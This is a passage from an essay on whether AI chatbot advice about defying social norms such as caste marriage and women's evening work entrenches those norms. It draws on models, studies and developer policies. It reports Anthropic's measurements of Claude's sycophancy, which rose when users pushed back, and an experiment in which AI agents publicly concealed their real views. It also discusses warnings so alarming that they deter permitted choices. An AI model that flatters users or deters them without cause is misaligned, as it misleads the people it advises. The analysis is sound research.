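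Rai and colleagues asked separately what observers would do and what they should do. A researcher could use the same two questions for another check, by raising the stated likelihood that the in-laws will punish the woman. The system's forecast of punishment should rise, but its answer about whether they ought to punish her should stay the same. When Rai and colleagues asked for the ideal reaction, models tended to move from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. At least for everyday offences, then, the models seem to recommend punishment as well as predict it.

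Advice based on accurate reasoning might still convey approval of the norm. To test this, people who live under the norm could read different versions of a reply and say whether they think the adviser supports the norm, who would impose the penalty, and what the user could do without it. The versions should be about equally long, because readers might otherwise respond to the extra attention in a longer reply. People with local knowledge should separately judge whether the warnings are accurate and the protective steps safe, because a reply that eloquently blames the brothers but underestimates the danger they pose would be worse than the bare cost model's reply.

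Van Nuenen's study, which seems to be the closest published work, measured how far models' advice differed from that of Reddit commenters. It didn't vary the penalty or check what happened to anyone who followed the advice, so it doesn't test the proposal. Its results suggest that instructions alone may be an unreliable fix. When van Nuenen told the models to reply as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38 per cent, but the gap in granting permission grew by 77 per cent. A developer who instructed a system not to endorse norms would need to measure separately what it recommends, what it permits and whom it holds responsible.

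## Can advice that is prudent for each user keep a norm in place for all?

When the expected sanction is large enough, a system using a cost model advises the user to comply, which may be the right advice for her. But the probability of the sanction, which has been treated as fixed so far, often depends on how many other people comply, and some of them may be asking the same system what to do.

### Right for each woman, wrong for the town

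Suppose all the women in a town would like evening jobs. As before, breaking the norm is worth 10 to each woman and the sanction subtracts 40. The families who keep to the norm punish those who break it, so the probability of the sanction is 0.5 times the share of women who still comply.

| Share already working evenings | Probability of sanction | Value to one more woman of joining them |
|---|---|---|
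| 0% | 0.5 | −10 |
| 10% | 0.45 | −8 |
| 40% | 0.3 | −2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 2 |
| Nearly 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 10 |

When 10 per cent of the women work evenings, another woman who joins them can expect to lose 8. A chatbot that advises the other 90 per cent one at a time will correctly tell each of them not to, so the norm will stay in place. Yet if all the women worked evenings, nobody would be left to punish them, and each would gain 10. The tipping point is 50 per cent, and no woman can raise the share that far by herself.

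The chatbot has made no mistake, since its forecast is accurate and it doesn't treat the norm as binding in itself. But when its users comply with the norm, they help make the same forecast accurate next year.

Prudent advice can also hurt the people who ignore it. The 10 per cent of women who already work evenings, perhaps because they underestimated the danger, lose 8 each on average. If the chatbot persuades half of them to stop, the share falls to 5 per cent, and those who carry on can expect to lose 9 each.

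Above 50 per cent, the same chatbot would encourage every woman to go ahead, which would help to end the norm. A chatbot that weighs the risks for one user at a time therefore tends to push a town towards whichever outcome is already closer. Aunts and friends give prudent advice too, but they disagree with one another, and now and then one of them persuades a young woman to take a risk where her neighbours can see it. If many women consult one model and get much the same answer, there may be fewer such examples.

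### How a tiny error can stop a change

Real women would differ in how much they value the work, which makes the outcome harder to predict. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people who might join a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If every threshold were one higher, nobody would start.

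The same thing can happen in a group of 100 women who want evening work. Suppose it is worth 20 to the keenest, 19.8 to the next, and so on down to 0.2. While no one works evenings, the keenest woman faces an expected penalty of 0.5 × 40 = 20, so she breaks even. If she starts, the penalty falls to 19.8 and the second woman breaks even too. If the rest follow in turn, all 100 end up working evenings, the penalty disappears, and together they gain 1,010.

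Now suppose a chatbot overestimates the penalty by 1 per cent. It tells the keenest woman that she can expect to lose 0.2, so she stays at home and nobody else has a reason to start. The error makes almost no difference to her, because she would only have broken even by going first, but it leaves the group 1,010 worse off.

The example is unusually fragile because each woman depends on exactly one other woman going before her. A real town might have a dozen women who would go first regardless of what others did, or a gap in the thresholds that stops the change halfway. Granovetter's broader lesson is that two nearly identical groups can behave in opposite ways, so an observer can't infer people's attitudes from what the group does.

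### Reasonable choices that preserve a norm

The philosopher Ann Cudd applied this kind of reasoning to oppression in *Oppression by Choice* (1994). In her example, a man and a woman with equal talents have children, and one of them needs to spend more time at home. Women earn less on average, so the family loses less income if the woman does. Many couples reason the same way. Employers come to expect women to cut back, so they pay and promote women less, which gives the next couple the same financial reason to choose the woman. Cudd doesn't blame the women, because unjust institutions have limited their options.

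A financial adviser could recommend this arrangement to every couple and be right about each household's income. The chatbots that ranked flexible hours higher for women and set them lower salary targets had not been asked to weigh a couple's options, but their advice would feed into the same loop if women took it.

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie described how such a loop can break. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, largely because a girl with natural feet could not expect a good marriage. A family that stopped on its own would have sacrificed its daughter's prospects, so an adviser to any one mother might have told her to carry on. Reformers explained the harm and organised associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet.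 The second promise made the first safer to keep because it ensured that there were husbands for daughters with natural feet. Mackie cites figures from one rural area south of Beijing, where footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to zero by 1919. Political and economic changes may also have contributed to the decline.

The women in the town could do something similar. If 60 per cent of them pledged to start evening work on the same day, each would expect to gain 2, whereas a woman who started alone would expect to lose 10. A cost model would recommend the pledge to each of them, but only if the pledge were among its options, and it would not be if those options were limited to what one user could do by herself this week.

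Penalties can also fall because the meaning of an act changes. In Galindo-Silva (2026), *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, people decide whether to keep questioning established practice. Observers see someone ask for a reason but can't tell whether she is careful or hostile. They assume she is careful if questions are common, but if questions are rare, they assume she is hostile and stop cooperating with her. Under some conditions the model has two stable cultures, one with plenty of questioning and one with little, and an unstable culture between them that works much like the tipping point in the town.

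Galindo-Silva adds a slower danger, that people who expect punishment for questioning may stop forming judgments of their own. Protecting dissenters then lets people voice only the judgment they still have, and they regain the rest no faster than they get occasions to change their habits. This is a mathematical model without data, and it covers public questioning in general, not chatbots. But it suggests that even a sympathetic chatbot could support a norm if women took to it the questions they would otherwise have asked aloud, because public questions would become rarer and might look more hostile.

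### When norms don't tip

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups, where pairs of players earned money by choosing the same name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers had a committed minority always use the same alternative. Minorities of about 25 per cent or more changed the whole group's choice, while smaller ones failed.

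That figure does not apply to oppressive norms. The players lost a little money when their names didn't match, and nobody had a stake in the old name. In the town, the tipping point depends on the penalty. If the penalty is 4,000 instead of 40, breaking the norm becomes worthwhile only when 99.5 per cent of the women already break it.

Some norms may have no tipping point. Suppose a few relatives would punish a woman whatever the neighbours did, so that the probability of a sanction never fell below 0.3. Breaking the norm would then be worth −2 to her even if every other woman in town worked evenings. The brothers in Karnataka may be relatives of this kind. A growing number of marriages across caste could protect their sister, but only if the brothers care what the neighbours think.

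In *The Promise and the Peril of Using Social Influence to Reverse Harmful Traditions*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) modelled campaigns against female genital cutting among people who tend to copy one another. The effect on people a campaign had not reached ranged from negligible to essential, and it could be very small when people differed widely in how attached they were to the tradition. Campaigns often start with the families most willing to stop, but they found that starting with a representative sample was a more reliable way to influence everyone else. They also found that success could depend on breaking the link between the tradition and the group's identity.

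People who ask a chatbot about breaking a norm are probably more willing to break it than their neighbours are, so their defiance might influence few others. If so, prudent advice to comply would do less to entrench the norm. The size of the harm therefore depends on the norm, and a developer can't assume that every cautious reply helps keep a norm in place.

### Assistants that remember old values

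An assistant can slow change without ever mentioning a penalty, simply by working from an out-of-date picture of its user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this possibility. They work at Google DeepMind, an AI company. In the simplest version of their model, one person has values V, her assistant has a model M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. Two equations describe how V and M change:

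rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Her experience pulls her values towards E at a rate w. Her assistant pulls them back towards M, its record of what she used to value, with strength α. The assistant updates this record at a rate λ.

If E moves at a steady speed, V and M eventually move at the same speed but trail behind it. M trails V by the speed divided by λ, because the assistant is always learning what she valued a little earlier. That gap keeps pulling her back, and her values end up behind E by

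lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × speed of E

The default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Without the assistant's pull (α = 0), the lag is 20 times the speed, so her values suit the conditions of 20 steps ago. With the default pull, the lag is 40 times the speed. Faster updating, with λ = 0.5, would reduce the lag to 24 times the speed, but no rate of updating would bring it below 20 times.

In the model so far, the world changes at its own pace and only the user falls behind. In an extension that matters more for norms, people's values also affect how fast their institutions change, so the assistants hold back their users, who hold back the institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Suppose that institutions respond to people's average values at a rate of 0.05 (an invented figure). With the other settings at their defaults and no pull from the assistants, institutions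 change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The assistants' pull reduces that fraction to a third.

Users might not notice. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its picture of them no longer fits, but if the assistant keeps a user's values close to that picture, she never sees a mismatch. After a sudden change in conditions, simulated people with a strongly influential assistant remained poorly adapted to the new conditions and kept using it heavily.

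However, the equations contain no sanctions. Tomašev and colleagues let people's welfare fall as their values depart from E, and describe this as pressure to fit in. But the penalty never affects how V changes, and it doesn't shrink when more people break the norm. The model therefore has no tipping point, and it can't represent a woman whose values changed years ago but who still complies out of fear.

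The model also treats movement towards E as good. If conditions changed so that obedient daughters did better, E would move towards obedience, and an assistant that held on to a woman's earlier values would protect her. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish good changes from harmful ones. Their suggestion to weaken the assistant's pull when its user is far from E has the same weakness, because the assistant must estimate which values suit her circumstances, and people who disagree about a norm will disagree about that estimate. Finally, the results come from equations and simulations, so the doubled lag illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the effect of any real assistant.

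### DeepSeek's advice to Chinese women

Evidence from real conversations comes from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform whose users are mostly young women. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, women there began to post its answers to questions such as how a woman can live without regrets. *When LLMs Enter Everyday Feminism on Chinese Social Media* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 139 of these answers, posted by May 2025, and 3,211 comments on them.

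The researchers identified 842 achievements that the answers encouraged women to pursue. They classed 79 per cent as adapting to existing structures and 21 per cent as pursuing power and rights. Career advice stressed skills and promotion but seldom mentioned discrimination. In one answer, DeepSeek recommended a spreadsheet of skills and certificates that would lead to promotion within three years. Advice on marriage and family mostly assumed that women would marry. In another answer, DeepSeek called poverty "Original Sin" and told women to spend their weekends on a second job.

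Most of DeepSeek's answers left out the obstacles altogether, so none of this shows that it prudently advised against defying a norm because of the penalties. But the reason for the advice may not matter much to whether the norm lasts. If thousands of women respond to unfair workplaces by collecting certificates, their employers have little reason to change.

The suggestions that did challenge norms were often careless. Zhang and colleagues found 102 that confronted norms directly, typically without mentioning what a woman would need to carry them out. For example, DeepSeek told women that they could start again at any age by studying abroad or getting divorced, but not how to pay for it. Seven suggestions were dangerous or illegal, such as painting feminist graffiti in the Tokyo subway. Only 74 of the 842 suggestions acknowledged the obstacles and offered practical ways to deal with them,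 such as finding allies, recording evidence and using legal channels. The same chatbot thus gave a lot of advice that could entrench norms and a little that was reckless, but seldom the kind of advice a cost model would give.

Public comments on DeepSeek's answers could add to this effect. About half of the comments endorsed the answers, and 16 per cent rejected them. Nearly three-quarters of the rejections were of suggestions that subverted norms. A reader of the comments would learn which ambitions other women applaud and which they call nonsense, and beliefs of that kind sustain a norm. Some commenters also noticed what the advice left out. One asked how people with only a primary education could be expected to "read more books".

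The 79 per cent figure has several limitations. Users chose which answers to post, and a question about self-improvement invites that kind of advice. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the answers with what DeepSeek told men, or with what other women advised. They also classified earning more money as adapting, but a woman with her own income is often better able to resist her family later, like the Gambian rice growers whom Kandiyoti described. Some advice they counted as adaptation could therefore eventually weaken a norm. The study also didn't check whether the women acted on what they read.

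### AI agents that keep quiet

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tests whether AI systems reproduce pluralistic ignorance among themselves. It uses group discussions on topics ranging from office attendance to paternity leave. Each group had 20 agents controlled by language models, with 16 instructed to oppose a policy privately and four to support it. The opponents were also told that other people seemed to support the policy, and were told to try to fit in.

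Eight models each took part in 100 such scenarios. Depending on the model, between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents failed to oppose the policy in public. They had partly been told to do this, so YS removed both the instruction to fit in and the statement about other people's support, but the rates still ranged from 52 to 92 per cent. When asked privately, the agents also underestimated how many others opposed the policy.

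Next, YS inserted a message in which someone admitted to serious concerns and asked, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" This led to a large rise in open opposition in 48 per cent of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but in at most 26 per cent for each of the other seven models, and in none for one of them. Telling agents that 80 per cent of the group opposed the policy worked less well than a vague remark that several people shared the concerns, and the most conformist models barely responded to either. The men in Riyadh, by contrast, changed their behaviour when they learned how many of their neighbours supported working wives.

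The agents' silence also depended little on the likely penalty for speaking. They conformed about as much when a few people had casually mentioned a policy as when a chief executive or a government had imposed it. Someone who weighed penalties would speak more freely in the first case.

YS warns that simulations like these may make norms look more stable than they are. A charity that used one to plan a campaign could wrongly conclude that the campaign was hopeless. The experiment is weaker evidence about advice, because the agents were not advising anyone and had nothing to lose. The scoring also counted neutral remarks as conformity, using a keyword search that agreed with human judgments 82 per cent of the time. Still, people may soon send assistants to negotiate for them, perhaps over a school's dress code or a housing association's rules. If those assistants behaved like these agents,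 most people could oppose a rule without learning that they were in the majority.

### Helping people to speak and to count each other

Chatbots can also make private disagreement more public. *Without AI, I Would Never Share This Online* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by the researchers who studied DeepSeek's answers, reports interviews with 20 women who had posted conversations with a chatbot about their experiences as women. Many had never otherwise posted about those experiences.

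The women said chatbots had turned their confused feelings into accounts that others could follow, or had connected a private problem to a wider one, which made it seem worth sharing. DeepSeek told one woman that her burnout was a warning sign, not a personal failure, which encouraged her to post about it. Another woman posted that a classmate had sexually assaulted her, and included the verdict of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, that his behaviour was assault. She hoped more people would take her side if they saw that the AI had. A third said she was less afraid of criticism when she posted the AI's words, because few critics could claim to know more than it did.

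This matters for the norm because a public post can change other people's beliefs, whereas private reassurance changes only the user's. It may also reduce the sanction, if readers hesitate to attack someone backed by an apparently neutral authority. But Zhang and colleagues interviewed only women who had posted, so they could not learn how often a chatbot talks someone out of speaking. They also relied on the women's memories and did not measure the backlash. A chatbot that reduced a woman's fear but not the danger would have been reckless. The researchers add that chatbots favour calm, reasoned accounts, which could make anger seem less acceptable, although anger has long been important to feminist protest.

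A widely used assistant could also correct mistaken beliefs about other people by telling a user what a reliable survey has found about her neighbours, as the researchers in Riyadh told the men. It could run a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have joined. In the town, a woman might say, "I'll start if 60 per cent of us do," and risk nothing until the number was reached. The assistant would then give each user prudent advice while changing the norm.

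Both ideas have serious problems. A list of women who intend to defy their families is dangerous if it leaks, and a hostile relative could join the pledge to see who else had joined. Some women might sign and then stay at home, leaving the others exposed. An assistant that reported its users' opinions as the town's would probably overstate support for change. Accurate information can also strengthen the norm, because in some towns most people do support it, and learning this would discourage anyone who had thought otherwise.

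None of these studies measures whether AI advice has changed how many people follow a norm. The evidence consists of models, simulations, collected replies and interviews. An ordinary trial that gave some users a cautious chatbot and others a bolder one could miss the effect, because each group's behaviour would change the penalties the other group faced. To avoid this, researchers would have to assign whole towns or schools to one version or the other.

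### Does an adviser owe anything to the other women?

Suppose evening work is worth −8 to a woman who asks a chatbot for advice. If the chatbot has that figure and still encourages her to take the work so that others may benefit later, it uses her to change the town without her agreement. She would be right to feel betrayed if she found out, and other women would be right to stop trusting the chatbot.

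Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, offer terms for this conflict. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effects on other people. It has social alignment if it pursues society's broader goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network but also increases political polarisation is directly aligned but socially misaligned. The chatbot in the town looks similar, since it serves each user well but leaves all of them under the norm.

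The arithmetic of the town shows that the two kinds of alignment disagree less often than this suggests. Suppose that there are 1,000 women and 100 of them work evenings. If one more joins, she loses 8 on average. Her example lowers the probability of a sanction very slightly for the other 100, which is worth 0.02 to each of them, or 2 in total. The women as a group are therefore worse off by 6, and even a system that cared about all of them equally would tell her not to go alone. When 400 work evenings, one more woman loses 2 but the others gain 8. Only between 25 and 50 per cent does a lone woman's defiance harm her and benefit the women as a group. (This leaves out anyone whom she inspires to follow her.)

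Below 25 per cent, the problem is that the chatbot advises the women one at a time. A pledge would benefit each of them and the group, so loyalty to the user is no reason to keep quiet about one. Between 25 and 50 per cent, each woman's interests do conflict with the group's, and the objection seems right about what the chatbot may recommend. It should not present a loss as a gain, but loyalty doesn't require it to hide the benefit to others. Some women would accept a small risk for their neighbours' sake, just as some people who could settle a lawsuit go to court to set a precedent. A woman can't make that choice if the chatbot describes only what happens to her.

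Social alignment would not reliably favour change. Korinek and Balwit define it by society's goals, and a society that supports an oppressive norm may have keeping that norm as one of its goals. They also list social norms, along with laws and markets, as ways to make AI systems serve society. This works for a norm against polluting rivers, but if the norm is that women stay at home in the evening, social pressure would make the system enforce it.

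Direct alignment can also fail the person using the system. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and they note that these could be different parties. With a chatbot, the company controls the system and the woman only uses it. The company may prefer caution because missed opportunities are harder to trace to the chatbot's advice than disasters are. A reply that keeps a woman at home could then serve the company's interests and not hers.

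A company also makes decisions for all its users at once, such as whether an assistant can offer a pledge, how quickly it forgets old preferences and what the company tells employers about women in the district. Loyalty to the user settles little about these decisions, because they are not advice to anyone. Korinek and Balwit argue that conflicts between individual and social goals generally call for governance, because no operator has enough reason to resolve them alone. In the town, that could mean a law against punishing women who work evenings. If the law cut the probability of a sanction from 0.5 to 0.2 times the share who comply, a woman who went first would have an expected payoff of 10 − 40 × 0.2 = 2. The chatbot could then advise every user to take the job without asking any of them to make a sacrifice.

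## Is it enough to explain the risks and let the user choose?

A chatbot can't give legal protection to women who are penalized for working evenings, so its developer has to decide how it should advise them under the penalties that exist today. One policy, inform and defer, is to tell users what sanctions they may face and leave the decision to them. This is a good default for adults who can talk safely, because the chatbot mentions the penalty without treating the norm as fixed. It works less well for teenagers, for people under threat and for agents that act while their user is away.

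### The policy in four steps

A chatbot that applied the policy to the woman in Karnataka would do the following:

1. Ask about her circumstances, but only where an answer could change the advice. It might begin with whether anyone else reads her phone, then ask whether her brothers have ever hurt anyone, who knows about the relationship and where the couple could live.
2. State the likely sanctions, who would impose them and how uncertain the forecast is.
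3. Lay out her options, including ways to reduce the risk, such as a court order or a move to another city. Ending the relationship belongs on the list too, with its own costs, so that complying doesn't pass for the absence of a decision.
4. Leave the decision to her, then help her carry it out as safely as possible, whichever option she picks.

It is hard to state the risk both accurately and usefully. In the running example, she breaks even when the probability of the sanction is 25 per cent. Suppose the evidence fits anything from 5 to 30 per cent. She would learn almost nothing from "there may be some risk", and "about 17 per cent" would be more precise than the evidence allows. The chatbot could give her the range and explain what would put her near the top of it, such as an earlier attack on another couple in the family. She may be able to find out whether that has happened, which could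 help her more than the range itself.

### Why the decision should be hers

Even if the chatbot knew the exact probability of the sanction, it would not know what she should do, because that also depends on how much the marriage is worth to her. Suppose the probability is 50 per cent. If marrying her colleague is worth 10 to her, going ahead is worth 10 − 40 × 0.5 = −10 on average. If it is worth 30, going ahead is worth 30 − 40 × 0.5 = 10 on average. Two women with equally dangerous brothers could therefore have good reason to make opposite choices, and a chatbot that gave both the same recommendation would be wrong about one of them.

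Fear or a lifetime of living under the norm may have shaped what each woman says she wants, but the chatbot has no better evidence of how much the marriage matters to her.

She also knows her family. In the bargaining experiments by Exley and colleagues, women who were free to decline a negotiation seem to have declined mostly the ones they would have lost. But people can also misjudge their own communities, as the men in Riyadh did when they underestimated their neighbours' support for working wives. A person may understand the brother she lives with but misjudge what the town privately thinks. If so, she should supply the facts about her family, and the chatbot should supply surveys, laws and any records of how other couples fared.

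Deferring to the user overlooks anyone else who would face the penalty. In the Andhra Pradesh case, the brothers allegedly killed the bridegroom, not their sister. The woman in Karnataka can accept a risk for herself but not for her colleague. The chatbot can't ask him, so it should suggest that she show him the same warnings before they set a date.

### Safety planning with abused women

Specialist services for victims of partner violence already do something similar, called safety planning. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Safety Decision Aid for Women* notes that only a small proportion of abused women ever reach such services. Researchers have therefore built websites and apps that guide women who are planning on their own.

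One of these is myPlan, a free American app that grew out of the Internet Resource for Intervention and Safety (IRIS) project. The published protocol for a systematic review of such tools describes how it works. The user first learns the warning signs of an abusive relationship. She then completes the Danger Assessment, a weighted questionnaire that estimates how severe the abuse is and how likely it is to end in her death. Next she ranks her priorities, such as her child's welfare, by comparing them two at a time. The app uses the danger score and the ranking to draw up a safety plan, and it directs her to services that can help.

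Because the plan depends on both the score and the ranking, two women in equal danger can get different plans, which is close to what inform and defer requires. The Danger Assessment would be the hardest part to copy for other norms. Researchers have validated it for violent partners, and it may not help much in assessing a brother who has never hit anyone but has threatened to kill.

The evidence that such tools help is encouraging but narrow. The finished review, *Technology-based and digital interventions for intimate partner violence*, reports that the developers tested an early version with 90 English- and Spanish-speaking women in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. After a single use, the women reported less decisional conflict (roughly, how torn and unsure someone feels about a choice). This is a benefit, but a woman can also become more certain about a dangerous plan.

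A later randomised trial tested myPlan with college women aged 18 to 24 who were experiencing partner violence. *Concerned friends of intimate partner violence survivors* reports that myPlan significantly reduced their risk of suicide and their exposure to reproductive coercion, in which a partner interferes with contraception or pregnancy. These outcomes matter more than decisional conflict, though neither measures violence as a whole.

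This trial compared students who used myPlan with students who used an app giving general information about partner violence, according to the trial's plan, *A safety app to respond to dating violence for college women*. It can therefore show whether it helps to ask a woman about her circumstances and tailor the advice, but not whether a general warning is better than none.

Researchers have also chosen different outcomes to measure. iSafe is a New Zealand tool with much the same parts as myPlan, and *A web-based intervention for abused women* describes the iSafe trial as a replication of the IRIS trial. The designers chose depression and exposure to violence as the main outcomes and planned to follow women for a year. This is a demanding test, because a better plan changes what the woman does without changing what her partner does.

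Any assessment of inform and defer depends on how the developer measures success. Suppose 100 women marry across caste after being told, correctly, that each faces a 10 per cent risk of the sanction. In the running example, each gains 6 on average, but about ten suffer the sanction. A developer who asks whether the women understood the risk and chose what they wanted will call this a success, while one who counts only the ten will make the chatbot more discouraging.

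### Chatbots that didn't ask

General chatbots reach far more people than specialised apps. *Empathy, bias, and data responsibility* (Sanz Urquijo, López Belloso and Izaguirre-Choperena, 2025) compared two general chatbots, a customised ChatGPT and a small version of Meta's LLaMA, with AinoAid, a chatbot that a European project designed with survivors and professionals to support women facing gender-based violence. Each chatbot received the same 16 questions about abuse in general and three stages of an abusive relationship: rising tension, an attack and the apology that follows.

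| Chatbot | Emotional tone (−1 to +1) | Similarity of reply to question (1 = same meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AinoAid | −0.04 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA | −0.35 | 0.61 |

These scores are a poor guide to safety. The software that rated tone detects positive and negative language, so a clear warning that a husband may kill his wife would lower the score. A reply can also closely resemble the question and still leave out the danger.

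The researchers also read the replies and found that ChatGPT named local services in Spain, where the study took place, while LLaMA often gave general or American ones. None of the three systems asked the user for details that would have let it tailor its answer. None mentioned privacy during the conversation unless the user asked about it, although AinoAid shows a short note about data beforehand.

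The instructions may partly explain the missing questions. Sanz Urquijo and colleagues had told ChatGPT and LLaMA to "avoid asking invasive questions", and a chatbot could easily treat "Does he read your messages?" as invasive. AinoAid asked no questions either, though it didn't have this instruction. The test also used scripted questions with no live user, and the models are now old. The "Guided Supporter" prompt, which told ChatGPT to ask queer teenagers about their family and culture, improved its ratings only a little, so an instruction to ask may not be enough.

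### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both endorse parts of the inform-and-defer approach. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, the assistant may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but should respect her final decision. When her intent is unclear, it should give a safe answer if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" in ChatGPT. A chatbot that followed these rules would have told the Afghan boy about the death penalty.

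One default could work against this. To avoid trivial questions, the assistant should generally assume that a user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". This default concerns what users want, but a model could easily extend it to their relatives and assume an average family. Since most brothers are harmless, it would then skip the question that matters to the few users whose brothers could harm them.

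OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the document, in August 2026, that clarifies, among other things, how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. An example of such a premise might be "My family will come round once we're married."

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI concedes in the 2025 document that its models don't yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the document. For social norms, the most useful test would check whether a model asks about danger at home before it helps someone plan a difficult conversation.

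Anthropic sets out its aims for Claude in a document called a constitution. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) summarises the constitution's view of good guidance as honest and protective of the user's autonomy. These two aims can conflict, since an honest account of a frightening risk may push someone towards a choice she would not otherwise have made.

### Respecting a decision without changing the facts

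Anthropic's report also shows how people use Claude for such decisions. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these requests, 27 per cent were about health and wellness, 26 per cent about careers, 12 per cent about relationships and 11 per cent about personal finance.

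Anthropic then used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy. The classifier found it in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Users also pushed back against Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects. Across all subjects, the rate of sycophancy was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't.

A chatbot that informs a user and then defers to her can confuse respecting her decision with accepting her view of the facts. Suppose that five in 100 brothers would retaliate, and a woman answers a warning with "You don't know my brother. He would never hurt me." Her reply is evidence, since she does know him. If 90 per cent of women with harmless brothers would say this, and 50 per cent of women with dangerous ones (both figures are invented), the risk falls from 5 to about 3 per cent. If she then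 repeats it more angrily, that adds no evidence, and the chatbot's estimate should stay at about 3 per cent. It can help her with the conversation she has decided to have without telling her that the danger has gone.

Efforts to reduce sycophancy could also make a chatbot too skeptical of users. Anthropic treats it as a fault when Claude agrees outright that another person is in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. This is sensible in a quarrel between friends. But a woman who describes her brothers' threats is also giving only her side, and a chatbot that had learned to distrust such accounts might play the threats down. It can avoid this by saying, "If they said that, I would take it seriously," which warns her without claiming to know what happened.

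Anthropic used these findings to build training exercises about relationships. In a deliberately difficult test, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to the exercises alone, because other things had changed between the models. Claude models did the grading, and the researchers didn't know what users did afterwards.

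Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. For them, "talk to a lawyer" may be advice they can't follow. Only 22 per cent of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have done so without saying it.

### Warnings that deter too much

A reply can frighten someone out of a good decision even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the probability that the brothers will retaliate is 10 per cent, so that marrying is worth 6 to the woman on average. The chatbot describes three honour killings in detail, and she comes away believing that the risk is 30 per cent. Marrying would be worth −2 at that risk, so she decides against it. The chatbot left the choice to her, but the result is the same as if it had removed the marriage from her options.

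Developers could test for this problem by asking readers of a reply how likely they think the sanction is, then comparing their answers with the estimate behind the reply. If readers keep answering 30 per cent when the estimate is 10, the wording needs to change. Giving a count, such as "about 10 in 100", might help where a reliable figure exists. Where none exists, no wording can make the user's impression accurate, and toning down every warning would make replies reckless again, like the one to the Afghan boy.

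The order of the options can also steer people. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 per cent of users take whichever option comes first. A chatbot that always lists "wait until your family accepts him" first would add up to 4 percentage points to the share who wait. Their compliance could help keep the norm in place for everyone else. Shuffling the options would spread the effect evenly among them, but whichever came first could still sway the user.

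myPlan's approach of asking about priorities before drawing up a plan suggests a better rule. The chatbot could list first the options that best serve what the user ranked highest. This moves some of the influence from the developer to her, but the developer still decides which priorities she can rank. If the list includes family harmony and leaves out love, the ranking will favour compliance before she has answered a single question.

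### Teenagers and people under threat

Deferring to a 15-year-old is harder to justify than deferring to an adult, because a teenager may understand the danger less well and usually can't leave home. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). According to the release notes, the assistant should refuse to help a teenager conceal harm. Where there is a credible risk, it should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve parents, guardians, other trusted adults or professionals.

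These are good rules for most dangers that teenagers face, but they could go wrong when the danger comes from the family. If the 16-year-old whose brother wanted to kill gays and lesbians told her parents, he might find out from them. A model might also mistake hiding one's sexual orientation for hiding harm. OpenAI's wording allows for adults outside the family, so a careful model could follow it by asking the teenager who would be safe to tell before suggesting anyone. But a teenager may not know who is safe, as the ultra-Orthodox girl's case shows.

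A chatbot can reasonably defer less to a teenager about steps she can't undo, such as coming out to a violent relative, and still leave smaller choices to her, such as whether to confide in a particular friend. Many of her options will still be available, and safer, once she can support herself. But an adult whose family is about to arrange another marriage may lose options for good by waiting.

Adults may not be choosing freely either. The woman in Karnataka might tell the chatbot that she has decided to give up her colleague because her brothers have threatened to kill him. If the chatbot leaves the decision to her, her brothers still partly make it. More information won't solve this, because she may understand the threat perfectly. Pushing her into the marriage wouldn't help, because the chatbot would then be trying to decide for her too.

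Safety planning is a partial remedy. Only other people can remove the threat, but a woman can prepare for more than one decision. *A technology-based intervention to improve safety, mental health and empowerment outcomes* lists some of the first steps that myPlan suggests to every user, such as hiding money and important papers and packing a bag in case she has to escape. She can take these steps while she stays, and they make it easier to leave later. The chatbot could likewise help the woman in Karnataka keep her documents and savings out of her brothers' reach, whatever she has decided about the marriage.

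### When someone else may be reading

The survivors Sanz Urquijo and colleagues consulted were afraid that someone would find out they were looking for help. They advised against offering a chatbot through WhatsApp because many women fear that someone could take control of their phones. A woman in this position may be in danger just for asking a question, before she has broken any norm.

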